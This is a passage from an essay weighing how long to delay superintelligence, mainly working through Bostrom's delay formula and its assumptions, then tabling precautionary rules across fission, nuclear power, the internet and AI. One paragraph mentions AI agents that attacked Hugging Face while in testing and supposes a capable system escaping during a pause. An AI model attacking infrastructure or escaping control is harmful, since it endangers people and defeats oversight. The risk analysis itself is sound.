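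This rule would have allowed the internet, because delaying the ARPANET would have barely reduced the risk of extinction. Applying it to AI requires an estimate of how quickly a halt would make AI safer, which is more useful to argue about than the overall chance of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but expects researchers to learn nothing during a halt has little reason to want a short one.

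### Bostrom's case for surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyzes the same trade-off in far more detail and concludes that long delays are rarely worthwhile. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas people often compare it to Russian roulette. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

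His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97 per cent. The threshold falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence would add only 20 years.

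Few people face that all-or-nothing choice, so Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay. He assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years, after which the risk is still 19 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent but falls by only a hundredth each year, the formula recommends going ahead at once, because waiting buys too little safety.

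One of the inputs overstates how many people would die during a delay. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, so that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. That would be more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the yearly total implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The real rate is lower because most people are young and most deaths come late in life. With today's death rate of 0.75 per cent in the formula, the eight-month delay becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less because the population would grow older during the wait. The constant rate is a reasonable simplification for comparing now with never, but not for choosing among short delays.

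Bostrom also varies many other assumptions. Valuing distant years less than near ones generally makes the best delay longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that people are impatient to start it. So does being reluctant to gamble with one's life. Giving priority to the worst-off tends to shorten the delay, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an earlier calculation of this kind, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even higher risks.

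His more elaborate models favour a pause of months or a few years after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest then, because researchers could study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that the danger comes mainly with deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a company's tests, and a much more capable system might escape while researchers were studying it during the pause.

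In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but had set that work aside and might never finish it. The omission matters because anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk, as the table of break-even figures shows.

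Even people alive today want more than long lives for themselves. A reader in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that they also want the world to survive and to make sense to them. Someone else observed that, under the simple model, killing 97 per cent of humanity immediately would be justified if the remaining 3 per cent could then live 1,400 years each. Bostrom could reply that in his case everyone shares the same risk and nobody selects the victims. But most people would refuse the bargain even if a fair lottery chose the survivors, so they must care about more than the average length of life.

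*Full Speed Ahead*, an essay by a 58-year-old critic who fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and its position abhorrent. Bostrom mostly favours speed, though he says his models alone do not support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. If it exempted national security, AI work could move into military programmes with less oversight. These are reasons to design a halt carefully, and some are reasons not to start one yet, but they depend on politics that his equations leave out.

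### The rules applied to five cases

The table below applies each rule to what people knew at the time. A halt means stopping fission research in the countries willing to stop, postponing the first bomb test, no longer building reactors, not building the ARPANET, or no longer developing more capable general AI. Entries marked "disputed" depend on a disputed probability.

For AI, that probability is the chance of extinction or, in the last row, how much a year's delay would reduce it. Gardiner's conditions and the ruin rule require only that a danger be realistic or genuine, but people who put the chance of extinction near zero will say that it is neither. For fission, the disputed probability is the chance that Germany would have built a bomb while other countries waited. The entry for fission under the ruin rule is unclear for another reason. Knowledge of fission was irreversible once it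 had spread, but nobody in 1939 had serious grounds to expect worldwide ruin.

The catastrophe principle has no disputed entries, but it also forbids every halt that it demands.

| Rule | Fission research, 1939 | Igniting the atmosphere, 1942 | Nuclear power | Internet, 1969 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe principle | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Gardiner's conditions for maximin | No halt | Halt until checked | No halt | No halt | Halt (disputed) |
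| Catastrophic harm principle of Sunstein | Extra precautions | Check before testing | Extra precautions | Ordinary precautions | Extra precautions; a halt is disputed |
| Ruin rule of Taleb and colleagues | Unclear | Halt until nearly certain of safety | No halt on a small scale; strict precaution on a large one | Probably no halt | Halt (disputed) |
| Alexander's repeated bets | No halt | Halt until checked | No halt | No halt | Halt (disputed) |
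| Delay weighed against risk | No halt (disputed) | Check before testing | No halt | No halt | Delay if each year cuts the risk enough (disputed) |
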